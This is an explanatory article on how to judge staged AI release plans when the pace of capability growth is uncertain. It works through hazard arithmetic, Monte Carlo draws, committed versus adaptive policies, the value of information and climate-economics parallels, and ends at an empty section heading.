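# Assessing a fixed AI deployment plan when capability growth is uncertain

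## What a deployment plan and an outcome distribution are

An AI developer that publishes a release schedule, or a regulator that writes one into a licence, has to do so before knowing how fast the models will improve. Suppose a two-year schedule limits the newest system to a few hundred outside testers for the first six months, then opens it to paying customers. After a year the system may browse the web and run code, and in the second year it may work for days without a person approving each action. Depending on how fast progress is, the system released at that last step could be a modest assistant or something much stronger than anyone had in mind when they chose the date.

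A schedule of this kind, which widens access to AI systems or their use in steps, is called a staged deployment plan. One way to judge such a plan is to keep it unchanged and work out how it would turn out under many rates of AI progress, giving more weight to the more likely rates. This produces a spread of results instead of the single result a forecast would give. Nuclear engineers and environmental agencies have long used the same method to study reactors and pollutants, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

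### What a plan limits, and what it responds to

A stage can limit who uses a system, which tools the system can reach (a browser, a code interpreter, a bank account) and how long it may act without human approval. It can also limit compute, the chips and electricity that AI runs on. Limits on compute act earlier than the others, because they slow or redirect the development of the next model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares several compute limits in a model of how a regulator might pace a leading AI company. Most of them come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One of the group's examples reserves at least 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Another lets the company use only nine-month-old models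 for AI research.

Plans also differ in what can change them. Under a fixed path, such as a twelve-month pause that begins in month 10, the developer sets the steps and dates at the start and keeps to them whatever it learns. Under a gated rule, the developer commits at the start to a condition instead of dates. For example, wider access might begin when the system passes a certain safety test. Under Gan's risk ceiling, which is a gated rule, the company develops at full pace until the estimated monthly danger reaches a cap, then slows just enough to stay at the cap and moves the freed compute into safety research.

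An adaptive policy is any plan, chosen in advance, that responds to information as it arrives. A gated rule is the simplest kind. A more detailed policy might also specify how the size of later steps, or the threshold of the test, should change with the results of earlier stages. It can still respond only to what people have observed by then. In Gan's model, for example, the regulator commits to a rule, chance then determines how productive safety research is, and the company follows the rule, but the regulator never observes that productivity.

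Choosing between a fixed path and a gate partly means choosing whether the timing or the danger will be uncertain. Gan shows that if a rule fixes the shares of compute regardless of how well safety research is going, each level of capability arrives on the same date however productive that research turns out to be, so the danger varies. A ceiling limits the danger but makes the length of the delay uncertain. Gan also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo's result that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the ways in which society might learn about a technology's dangers. But a gate depends on good measurement. Inspectors need to see how a company classifies its computing to enforce a minimum share of compute, and somebody has to estimate the danger to enforce a ceiling on it.

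### Hazard

The usual measure of danger in these models is the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's model the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, though the arithmetic would be the same for a lesser disaster that can happen only once. The cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over a period, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over twelve months.

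Treating the cumulative hazard of 0.12 as a probability would count some danger twice, because the hazard in later months matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The probability of surviving a cumulative hazard of H is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For H = 0.12, this is about 11 percent.

The correction hardly matters for numbers this small, but it does for large ones. A catastrophe probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and if safety work halves that hazard, the probability falls only to 50 percent. A monthly hazard can exceed 1. In Gan's illustrative scenario it reaches 1.20 at the end of an unregulated race to very strong AI, and a constant hazard at that level would mean a probability of about 70 percent within a month. Hazards are awkward but useful because, unlike probabilities, they add across months and stages.

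Danger can come from having a system in the world or from moving to a stronger one. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of operation. Step hazard is the danger of the advance itself, of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Gan's accounting of the total, for a developer that neither pauses nor learns anything about safety on the way, comes in words to this:

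cumulative hazard = (state hazard at each level of capability × months spent at that level, summed over levels) + (step hazard of each advance, summed over advances)

Time appears only in the first bracket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes four upgrades, each with a step hazard of 0.05, and that whichever model it is running carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If the upgrades take one year, the total hazard is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, which gives a catastrophe probability of about 27 percent. If they take two years, the total is 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44, or about 36 percent. The slower schedule adds twelve months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged.

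This would be an argument against ever slowing down only if the extra months were idle, and proposals to slow AI assume that researchers will use the time to make later models safer. In Gan's full model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard in every later AI model. In the scenario, waiting through a twelve-month pause at the outset adds 0.018 of cumulative hazard, while the research done in that year cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. Those two percentages are judgements of the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research (how much a given quantity of it lowers later hazard) to reproduce them, so the example explains the mechanism but is not evidence of its strength. Nobody has measured that productivity. Waiting also adds so little hazard only because the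 first model is fairly harmless, and a year spent beside a much stronger one would add more.

How the danger of AI divides between state risk and step risk is disputed. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives an asteroid strike as the typical state risk, since the chance of being hit by 2030 is higher than the chance of being hit by 2029, and describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. Gan's scenario assumes an even split. If nearly all the danger lies in the steps, delay adds almost no risk, and any useful research done meanwhile is a gain. If much of it lies in operation, a slow schedule needs productive research just to offset the risk added by the delay.

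### Chance, ignorance and doubt about the model

A hazard of 0.01 a month can mean that the monthly probability of disaster is known to be 0.01, and chance determines whether one happens. It can also mean that the probability is a fixed but unknown number, and 0.01 is the average of people's guesses. Engineers call uncertainty due to chance aleatory and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates both with a safety valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is a matter of chance, while its true failure rate is a fixed number that engineers don't know.

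The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of convenience. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The two can also occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building, where the gusts are random but engineers estimate their statistics from limited records.

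For a deployment plan, the difference can be very large. If a developer runs one model for ten years with a known hazard of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent. If the model instead has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, with a hazard of 0.1 a month, and is otherwise perfectly safe, the average hazard is still 0.01 a month. But the probability of catastrophe over the ten years is only about 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard is zero throughout.

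Ignorance also shrinks with experience, as pure chance does not. In the second case, a year without catastrophe lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 3. An adaptive policy can make use of that, and a fixed path cannot. (How much a quiet year with today's model reveals about next year's stronger one is another matter.)

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number inside a model, such as the true hazard, the safety productivity or the doubling time of capability (the time in which some measure of it doubles). Model uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves. For example, capability might level off instead of continuing to double, or a system might be either safe or unsafe from the day it is switched on, which would make a constant monthly hazard the wrong description. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for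 Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) includes in model uncertainty the simplifications that any model needs, mistakes in its structure and the use of a model for the wrong purpose. The NRC lecture adds completeness uncertainty, which covers whatever the analysis leaves out, such as sabotage in a study of equipment failures. It also notes that the boundary between parameter and model uncertainty is somewhat arbitrary. An analyst who is unsure which of two equations is right can treat the choice as one more unknown quantity, but this only covers equations that someone has thought of.

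### Draws and the distribution they produce

To test a plan, an analyst first writes down a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, which gives its possible values and how likely each is. A computer then picks one value from every distribution. This set of values, called a draw, is one complete guess at how the world is. The computer runs the model with those values, records what the plan leads to, and repeats the process with thousands of new draws. This is Monte Carlo simulation, which dates from the 1940s and is routine in medicine. For example, the UK cost-effectiveness analysis *Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease with Early Motor Complications* sampled one value for every parameter, recalculated the costs and health benefits of each treatment, and repeated the process 10,000 times.

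Within a single draw, an unknown constant such as safety productivity keeps the same value every month, because it has only one true value. For chance events, the simulation can either sample month by month or convert the draw's cumulative hazard directly into a probability. The analyst also has to decide which quantities are correlated. If fast capability growth tends to go with fast progress in safety research, pairing them at random will give the wrong frequency for the dangerous combination of fast capability growth and slow safety progress. The EPA requires an acceptable analysis to discuss such dependencies and account for them.

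The outcome distribution is the spread of results that one plan produces across all the draws. A reader can use it to find the share of draws in which the plan opens its last stage to a system above a given level of capability, or in which the cumulative hazard passes a chosen limit. The outcome distribution can be no more reliable than the input distributions. Where directly relevant data are scarce, as the EPA says they usually are in its field, those input distributions express somebody's degree of belief.

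Running the model once, with the most likely value of every input, generally gives the wrong average. Suppose the capability of AI systems, on some measure, most likely doubles every six months, with a one-in-four chance that it doubles every four months and a one-in-four chance that it doubles every eight. After two years, capability has grown 16-fold in the most likely case, 64-fold in the fast case and 8-fold in the slow case. The average, weighted by probability, is 26-fold. The single run gives only 16-fold, even though six months is both the most likely doubling time and the mean, because the fast case is 48 above that figure and the slow case is only 8 below it.

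This follows from Jensen's inequality. *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (Savage, 2026) states the general point that when a calculation is nonlinear, the average of its results is not the result at the average inputs. The error can go in either direction. Uncertainty about the doubling time raises the average capability, whereas uncertainty about the hazard lowered the ten-year probability of catastrophe from 70 percent to 10 percent. A deployment model contains both kinds of curve, and intuition is a poor guide to which effect will be larger.

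Thom (2022), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model*, reports a real example of this gap from the evaluation of rivaroxaban, a heart drug, by the British health-assessment body NICE. The drug cost £16,602 for each additional year of healthy life when every input was set to its mean, but £8,138 over the full set of draws. Thom also compared the two methods on 10,000 invented cases, and they gave different verdicts on whether a treatment was worth its price in only about 2 to 7 percent of them. Using the mean inputs therefore usually gives the right verdict, but an analyst who has run only that calculation cannot tell whether the case at hand is an exception.

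## How one plan is tested against many possible growth rates

### The procedure

To simulate a plan, an analyst needs instructions that a computer can follow, such as "raise use to 40 percent of full release in month 13". A gated rule, which makes expansion depend on a test, also works if the test and its error rate are specified. A plan to expand access "as confidence grows" is too vague to simulate. The analyst has to fill any gaps the developer left in the plan, so the simulation then partly tests the analyst's guesses about what the developer would do.

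The analyst then chooses a distribution for each unknown quantity. An example for AI growth is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Thomas Kwa built the model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. He gave the uncertain inputs triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. For example, he put the share of AI research tasks that AI could already do in January 2026 between 25 and 50 percent. Kwa describes such ranges as educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on asking around. Each draw from the distributions produces one possible history of AI progress, and his charts show 40 of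 them. The model includes no deployment plan or hazard, so it cannot be used to judge a release schedule, but it could supply the growth rates for a simulation that includes both.

Kwa sampled the inputs independently, but correlations between them can greatly affect a test of a deployment plan. Suppose fast capability growth and unproductive safety research each have a 25 percent probability. They coincide in about 6 percent of draws if they are independent, in 25 percent if they always occur together, and in none if they never do. Neither distribution changes across these cases. An analyst can set the strength of the correlation with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions so that, for instance, high values of one tend to come with high values of another. Perrier (2025) uses copulas and Monte Carlo simulation to model the risks of AI inside larger workflows, and notes that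 there are few data on AI's effects from which to fit distributions. Correlations are usually even harder to estimate than ranges, so it makes sense to try several strengths and see whether the conclusion about the plan changes.

Some analysts write out a short list of cases by hand instead of sampling. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) does this to plan routes for a fleet of cargo ships. Fuel prices, cargo demand and freight rates can each rise by 20 percent, fall by 20 percent or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations. The paper keeps the 13 that make economic sense (for example, higher fuel prices with steady demand appear only with higher freight rates) and gives them equal probability. A reader can check every case, but the list leaves out anything outside the chosen range, such as a doubling of the fuel price. This matters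 for AI growth because the extreme cases can account for most of the danger.

The computer draws a set of values from the distributions and steps through the plan month by month. For each month it works out the system's capability, looks up the stage the plan has reached, calculates the hazard and adds it to the running total. At the end it records the probability of catastrophe, the benefits of the use the plan allowed, and any other results of interest, such as the system's capability on the day the last stage opened. After many draws, the analyst can summarise the results by their average or by the expected shortfall, which is the average result in the worst few percent of draws.

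An analyst comparing two plans should test both on the same draws of the growth rate. Otherwise one plan might happen to get more cases of fast growth than the other, and part of the difference between their results would be due to luck.

It also helps to vary one input at a time. Kwa set each parameter to a series of fixed values while sampling the others. His forecast changed most with the rate at which further software improvements become harder to find and with how much AI has to improve to automate more of the work. For a deployment plan, the same exercise would show which unknowns are worth researching before the plan begins.

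### A three-stage plan

In this invented example, a developer plans to release an AI system in three yearly stages, at 10, 40 and 100 percent of full release. Capability starts at 1 and grows steadily, doubling every 12 months with probability 1/4, every 6 months with probability 1/2 and every 4 months with probability 1/4. The monthly hazard is 0.0001 × use × capability, where use is the fraction of full release. All of the hazard is state hazard, and no safety research takes place.

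Because capability grows within each stage, the hazard has to be added up along a curve. For a doubling time of D months, this gives

cumulative hazard of a stage = 0.0001 × use × (D / ln 2) × (capability at the end − capability at the start)

With a doubling time of six months, D / ln 2 is 8.66, and capability goes from 1 to 4 in the first year, to 16 in the second and to 64 in the third. The three stages add cumulative hazards of 0.0003, 0.0042 and 0.0416. The total is 0.046, which gives a catastrophe probability of 4.5 percent. Nine tenths of the total hazard comes from the last year.

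The developer could also hold back in the third year and stay at 40 percent. The table compares the two plans.

| Doubling time | Probability | Capability at the start of year 3 | Catastrophe probability with full release in year 3 | Catastrophe probability if use stays at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/4 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 16 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 4 months | 1/4 | 64 | 23.8% | 11.0% |
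| Average | | | 8.4% | 3.9% |

With only three possible growth rates, the weighted average is exact and needs no random draws. For a continuous range of rates, the average is an estimate from random draws, and its accuracy depends on what the computer records for each one. If it simulated each catastrophe as a yes or a no, 10,000 draws would give an average near 8.4 percent with a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points. Recording the probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), would reduce the standard error to about 0.09 points. The yes-or-no method would need more than nine times as many draws to be as accurate.

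Suppose that full release in the third year, compared with staying at 40 percent, has benefits worth as much as a 3-percentage-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe. If capability doubles every 12 months, full release raises that probability by 0.4 points, for a net gain of 2.6. If capability doubles every six months, the increase is 2.4 points and the net gain is 0.6. Full release is therefore the better choice in draws with a combined probability of 75 percent. In the remaining draws, it raises the probability of catastrophe by 12.8 points, for a net loss of 9.8. Weighted by probability across all the draws, committing to full release is 1.5 points worse than staying at 40 percent.

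Full release loses 1.5 points on average across the draws, but it wins in three times as many draws as the alternative, so an analyst who counted wins would recommend it. An analyst who ran the model once, at the mean doubling time of seven months, would also recommend it, because at that rate it appears to gain 1.5 points.

### Four exercises that look alike

People can do quite different things with the same model and the same draws, and describe all of them as accounting for uncertainty.

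To *evaluate a committed plan*, an analyst runs the same plan under every sampled growth rate and reports the results, without optimising the plan. This is the right exercise if a developer has already published a schedule and a regulator wants to know how dangerous it is.

An analyst looking for the *best committed plan* evaluates many candidates this way and picks the one with the best average. Each candidate's steps and dates stay the same in every draw. *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) calls this kind of plan an open-loop policy, because the policymaker fixes every later decision at the start.

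To find the *best adaptive policy*, the analyst chooses a rule for responding to what people have observed by each date. Lemoine and Rudik call this a closed-loop or feedback policy. The rule is the same in every draw, but the steps it leads to can differ.

An analyst who *re-optimises* solves for the best plan separately in each draw, as if the developer had known that draw's growth rate. The average over the draws is then the result for a developer who always learns the growth rate just before deciding. The statistician Albert Madansky called this situation "wait-and-see" and used "here-and-now" for one in which the decision has to come first.

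In the example, the only decision is whether to open fully in the third year. The exercises give the following results, in points gained or lost compared with holding at 40 percent.

| Exercise | What the developer does in year 3 | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the committed plan of full release | Opens fully in every draw | −1.5 |
| Best committed plan | Holds in every draw | 0 |
| Best adaptive policy | Holds if the first two years show fast growth, otherwise opens | +0.9 |
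| Re-optimising | Holds if growth will be fast, otherwise opens | +0.9 |

The average never falls from one row of the table to the next. The best committed plan does at least as well as any particular committed plan because the analyst could have picked that plan. The best adaptive policy does at least as well as the best committed plan because following that plan regardless of news is itself an adaptive policy. Re-optimising does at least as well as any adaptive policy because a developer who knows the growth rate from the start can still do exactly what the adaptive policy would have done.

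*Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) obtains the committed problem from the wait-and-see problem by requiring the initial decision to be identical in every scenario. This constraint removes options, so it can never improve the best result. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, generalise this to problems with many periods. A decision-maker who knows more at each date can follow every policy available to someone who knows less, plus others that use the extra information.

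The ordering holds only if all the exercises use the same model, probabilities, list of possible actions and way of valuing results. It compares averages, so it can fail in a single draw. In one with slow growth, committing to full release beats the best committed plan by 2.6 points. The ordering also applies only to the best adaptive policy, because a badly designed gate can easily do worse than a fixed path.

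If an analyst searches for the best committed plan by trying hundreds of plans on the same few draws of the growth rate, the winner will come first partly because it happens to suit those draws. Its average result will therefore overstate how well it performs, and the analyst can correct this by evaluating it again on fresh draws.

The exercises also differ a lot in difficulty. Evaluating a committed plan requires only a simulation, and Lemoine and Rudik note that choosing the best committed plan is in principle not much harder than solving a model without uncertainty. Re-optimising means solving a long series of ordinary problems. Finding the best adaptive policy is much harder, because a good decision today depends on how well one could respond later in every situation that might arise. With several uncertain quantities, the number of situations quickly becomes unmanageable.

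Brown and Smith use the ordering to get around this difficulty. The average result from simulating any policy that uses only available information is a lower bound on how well the best adaptive policy can do, and the average from re-optimising is an upper bound. If the two averages are close, the analyst can stop looking for a better policy. In the example, the rule of holding whenever the first two years show fast growth earns 0.9 points, the same as re-optimising, so no adaptive policy could improve on it as long as full release and 40 percent are the only options.

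The gap is usually wider than this, and Brown and Smith find that the upper limit from re-optimising is often too high to be useful. They lower it by subtracting a penalty when the imaginary decision-maker uses information from the future. A perfect penalty would bring the limit down to the value of the best real policy, but calculating it requires already knowing the solution, so analysts use approximations.

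### What it would be worth to know the growth rate

The value of perfect information is the average result of re-optimising minus the average result of the best committed plan. In the example, it is 0.9 points. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes this as the most it would be worth paying for a survey or other investigation before making the plan. A forecasting project that cost the developer the equivalent of 2 points would be a waste even if its forecast were perfect.

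Madansky gives the example of a factory in *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming* (1959). The factory ships goods to an outlet for $1 apiece before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 70 to 120 items. If the outlet runs short, the factory buys the missing items locally for $2 apiece. The best committed plan is to ship 95 items, at an average cost of $107.50. If the factory knew the demand first, it would ship exactly that number and pay $95 on average (Madansky ignores the factory's stock limit in this calculation). Perfect information is therefore worth $12.50.

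For the factory, the mean forecast leads to the right plan, because 95 is also the mean demand, and the forecast is wrong only about the cost. In the deployment example, the single forecast leads to the wrong plan. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) uses the term "value of the stochastic solution" for the benefit of planning with the whole distribution instead of the expected values. This benefit is zero for the factory and 1.5 points for the AI developer, who would then gain only a further 0.9 points from knowing the growth rate perfectly.

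These figures assume that full release is worth 3 points. If it were worth more than the average extra danger of 4.5 points, the best committed plan would be to open fully. The value of perfect information peaks at about 2.1 points when full release is worth 4.5, because the developer is then least sure which plan to choose. It falls to zero if full release is worth less than 0.4 points or more than 12.8, since the decision would then be the same whatever the growth rate. A different hazard formula could also change which plan is best.

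The result also depends on what the developer learns before re-optimising. In the example, the developer learns the growth rate but not whether a catastrophe will happen, which remains a matter of chance. Suppose instead that each draw also fixes how much cumulative hazard the world can take before a catastrophe, and that the developer knows this number too. The developer would then hold back only in the 4.5 percent of draws in which full release causes a catastrophe that holding back would have avoided, and would gain the 3 points in all the others. The average gain would be about 2.9 points instead of 0.9, but two thirds of it would come from predicting chance events, which no research could do. Brown and Smith make a similar distinction for a shop that doesn't know how its products will sell, which might learn how popular each one tends to be without learning exactly what customers will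 buy.

Re-optimising is therefore useful for valuing information and for setting an upper limit, but it produces a different plan for each draw, so it does not give anyone a single plan to follow. Averaging these plans gives a poor one, because each was chosen as if the growth rate were known. In the example, the re-optimised plans allow full use in three quarters of the draws and 40 percent in the rest, so the average is 85 percent. If the benefit rises in proportion to the extra use, committing to 85 percent loses 1.2 points compared with holding at 40 percent and is almost as bad as full release.

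Lemoine and Rudik identify the same confusion in climate economics. When a study finds the best emissions policy for each possible sensitivity of the climate and then averages the policies, only the person running the model is uncertain about the climate, because the policymaker inside the model always knows the sensitivity. Crost and Traeger (2013) found in *Optimal climate policy* that, for one widely used climate model, this method can even give the wrong answer about whether uncertainty calls for more caution or less.

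### What a gate can recover

A developer who does not know the growth rate at the start may still learn it in time to decide on the third stage. After two years, capability in the example is 4, 16 or 64. A rule that opens the third stage only if capability is then below 32 separates fast growth from the other two cases and gains the full 0.9 points. Waiting two years to learn the rate loses nothing because the plan for those years is the same in every draw. If the developer could also change the plan for the second year, knowing the rate earlier would add some value that a rule applied at the end of that year could not.

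Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the gate misses fast growth a fifth of the time. In 5 percent of all cases, the developer opens fully when it should have held. Each of these mistakes loses 9.8 points, which lowers the average by 0.49 points. The gate then adds about 0.45 points, half of what a perfect gate would add. If it missed fast growth more than about 38 percent of the time, the developer would do better to commit to 40 percent without a gate.

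A test can also raise a false alarm and hold the system back when growth is slow or moderate. A false alarm loses 1.3 points on average, compared with 9.8 for a missed case of fast growth, so a strict threshold is usually worth some false alarms. For example, if the developer can cut the rate of missed cases from 20 to 10 percent by accepting false alarms in 20 percent of the slower cases, the average gain rises from 0.45 to about 0.51 points, even though the total number of mistakes increases.

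The timing of the test affects how often it misidentifies the growth rate. After one year, capability in the example is 2, 4 or 8, so each level differs from the next by a factor of two. After two years the factor is four. A measurement too noisy to distinguish the cases reliably after one year might therefore be good enough after two. But if the developer's assumption about growth is wrong, a later test means the developer acts on it for longer.

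The example also makes learning easy, because growth becomes apparent with time however widely people use the system. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation under uncertainty about a technology's dangers, allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. Waiting delays benefits that society is impatient for, while doing is risky because the technology is irreversible. Restraint today has option value in this model because society can still halt tomorrow if it learns in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. A gate works best when most of the relevant learning comes from waiting. If a developer can discover a danger only by releasing the system widely, holding back also delays the discovery, and some of the harm may occur before there is anything to measure at the gate.

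### Fixed dates and fixed thresholds

Analysts can mean different things by holding a plan fixed. In the example, the dates are fixed, so capability varies with the growth rate. The last stage always opens after 24 months, when the system has a capability of 4 if growth is slow and 64 if growth is fast, so the same plan can permit the release of a system 16 times as capable.

The developer could instead fix the levels of capability, opening the second stage when capability reaches 4 and the third when it reaches 16. With a doubling time of six months, the stages still open after 12 and 24 months. They open after 24 and 48 months if the doubling time is 12 months, and after 8 and 16 months if it is four months. Each stage now begins at the same level of capability in every draw, but nobody knows in advance when it will begin.

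This can make fast growth more or less dangerous, depending on the period over which the analyst measures risk. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the plan with fixed thresholds, both over three years and over the whole period until capability reaches 64.

| Doubling time | First three years | Until capability reaches 64 | Months until capability reaches 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 8.8% | 72 |
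| 6 months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 36 |
| 4 months | 25.1% | 3.0% | 24 |

Over three years, fast growth is by far the most dangerous case. It is slightly more dangerous here than under the plan with fixed dates, because the last stage opens eight months earlier and capability then continues to 512. When the cases are compared up to the same capability level, slow growth is the most dangerous, because all the hazard in the example is state hazard and a slowly improving system spends three times as long at each level as a fast one.

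In the table's plan, access widens once capability reaches a threshold, as it might if a company were waiting for a product good enough to sell. A threshold can also be used to hold deployment back when capability is high, as with the gate after the second year. Both thresholds are fixed in advance, but only the gate protects against fast growth.

The uncertainty about dates can be large. Gan sets his risk ceiling to delay development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes in his central case. The same ceiling causes a delay of 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Gan compares the choice between such a ceiling and fixed shares of compute to the economist Martin Weitzman's problem of whether to regulate through prices or quantities. Each instrument fixes one outcome and leaves the other uncertain. A simulation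 of a plan with fixed dates therefore needs to report the spread of capability and danger at each stage, while a simulation of a plan with fixed thresholds also needs to report how long each stage might take to arrive.

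## Economic models with plans re-solved at each draw and plans held fixed

Climate economists argued about these exercises before anyone applied them to AI. A government setting a carbon tax faces much the same problem as a developer with a release schedule. It must act before it knows how fast the economy will grow or how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. Economists study this problem with integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. One of the most widely used is DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus.

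### Averaging the best plans

Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, describe how Nordhaus dealt with uncertainty in 2008. He solved DICE for each random draw of selected parameters, then averaged the resulting carbon taxes to predict the best one. This method re-optimises the plan for each draw and treats the average of those plans as a plan.

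Lemoine and Rudik use a two-period case to show where the error comes from. A planner who doesn't know how sensitive the climate is should emit until the benefit of one more ton equals the average damage it does across the draws. The Monte Carlo method instead finds the emissions level where benefit equals damage in each draw, then averages those levels. The two answers generally differ unless the benefit of an extra ton falls in a straight line as emissions rise.

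Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of a further unit of emissions is 1/e when emissions are e, and that each unit does damage of either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. A planner who knew the damage would emit 2 units in the first case and 0.5 in the second, an average of 1.25. A planner who doesn't know the damage should emit 0.8 units, because the benefit of a further unit then equals the average damage, which is also 1.25. A planner who was certain that the damage was 1.25 would emit the same amount, so uncertainty doesn't change the best committed plan here. Averaging the two plans made with known damage wrongly suggests that uncertainty justifies emitting over 50 percent more.

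The curve in this example bends the way it does in most economic models. The same bend makes people save more when their future income is uncertain. The planner in a Monte Carlo run never does this, because nothing is uncertain within that run. On its own, this mistake makes the averaged emissions too high.

Lemoine and Rudik identify another condition for the two answers to agree, which concerns later decisions. In a Monte Carlo run, the planner chooses next period's emissions to suit the true climate sensitivity. A real planner sees only next period's temperature and can do equally well only if they can infer the sensitivity exactly from it, or if knowing the sensitivity would not change the decision. The gate in the three-stage example could match re-optimising because the growth rate could be inferred from capability after two years.

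In 2013, Crost and Traeger tested the averaging method against a version of DICE in which the planner faces uncertainty about climate damage in every period. The averaged results sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong, and they were also contradictory. Policy looked stricter when measured by the share of emissions cut, but laxer when measured by the money spent on cutting them. Lemoine and Rudik report the same contradiction with the directions reversed. This can happen because the analyst averages the two quantities separately, over economies that have developed differently, so the averages need not describe a policy a government could carry out.

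In their 2010 paper, Crost and Traeger re-solved DICE for each draw and averaged the results. In the first part of the century, the averaged path was warmer than their comparison path but had less climate damage. No single world in the model could follow that averaged path, because damage in the model rises with temperature.

Averaging doesn't always cause large errors. In the same paper, the averaged path for the carbon tax was surprisingly close to the path chosen by a planner who faced uncertainty about climate sensitivity throughout. One weakness of this test is that Crost and Traeger drew a new climate sensitivity every year, which lets high and low years partly cancel out, although the true sensitivity is fixed but unknown. Still, the result suggests that an analyst can't tell in advance how large the error from averaging will be. Cai (2020) reviews this literature in *The Role of Uncertainty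 in Controlling Climate Change* and similarly concludes that averaging may help in some cases and give very biased answers in others.

### Where the unknown enters the model

Crost and Traeger also found that the effect of uncertainty depended on which part of the damage formula was uncertain. DICE calculates climate damage by raising the temperature increase to a power, normally 2, and multiplying the result by a coefficient. Uncertainty about the coefficient slightly lowered the best carbon tax, while uncertainty about the power raised it considerably.

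Their figures for a warming of 3°C show why. With the standard values, the damage is about 2.56 percent of output. One standard deviation either way in the coefficient gives 1.39 or 3.73 percent, which averages 2.56. One standard deviation either way in the power gives 1.74 or 3.75 percent, which averages about 2.75. At 6°C the same two powers give roughly 5.5 and 19 percent, an average of 12.3, compared with 10.2 at the standard value. Uncertainty about the power therefore adds to the expected damage, and adds more as the world warms. (The coefficient has a small effect in the other direction because of how DICE subtracts damage from output.)

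The doubling time is in the exponent of the formula for AI capability, as the power is in the formula for climate damage, so uncertainty about it matters more the longer the plan runs. A fixed multiplier on the hazard, such as the 0.0001 in the three-stage example, is outside the exponent, so uncertainty about it widens the results by the same proportion in every year.

Jensen and Traeger (2012), in *Climate Policy and Growth Uncertainty*, studied uncertain economic growth, the closest climate counterpart to uncertain AI progress. They added a random shock to technological progress every year, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, or twice the initial growth rate. They adjusted the average shock so that the expected level of technology was the same as without uncertainty. Otherwise, the shocks would have raised expected technology, and the results would have combined the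 effect of a wider spread with that of a higher average.

Taking the growth shocks into account changed the planner's best carbon tax today by up to 23 percent. The tax rose or fell depending on how strongly people wanted to keep their consumption steady over time. Two planners who agree on the distribution of growth rates could therefore adjust the tax in opposite directions because they value steady consumption differently. The 23 percent measures how much growth uncertainty matters to a planner who allows for it, not the error from averaging.

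### What a harder calculation leaves out

To find the best adaptive policy, Lemoine and Rudik write the value of each situation as the planner's benefit this period plus the expected value of the next situation. A situation consists of the temperature and everything the planner has learned so far. A computer has to approximate the value of every situation the planner might reach.

This limits how detailed the rest of the model can be. Crost and Traeger's planner faces eight possible outcomes every year, each leading to eight more the year after. To keep the problem solvable, they replaced the movement of carbon between air and sea with a simple decay rate. They also let temperature respond to emissions immediately, although the response is delayed in reality and in the full DICE model. They adjusted the decay rate to compensate, but this was only a partial correction. Jensen and Traeger made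 similar simplifications.

Solving for the best AI deployment policy in this way will also improve the treatment of uncertainty but make the description of the technology cruder. With a fixed plan, the analyst only has to run simulations, so can use a more detailed model of testing, user behaviour or competition between companies.

The length of a time step can also change a model's solution. Cai cites work in which a model with ten-year steps gave a significantly different solution from one with yearly steps. He also points out that a planner in a model can learn only once per step, so the steps should match how often real data arrive. In a model of AI deployment with yearly steps, a developer could not react to a test result for up to a year, even if a real developer would react sooner.

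### Climate policy held fixed

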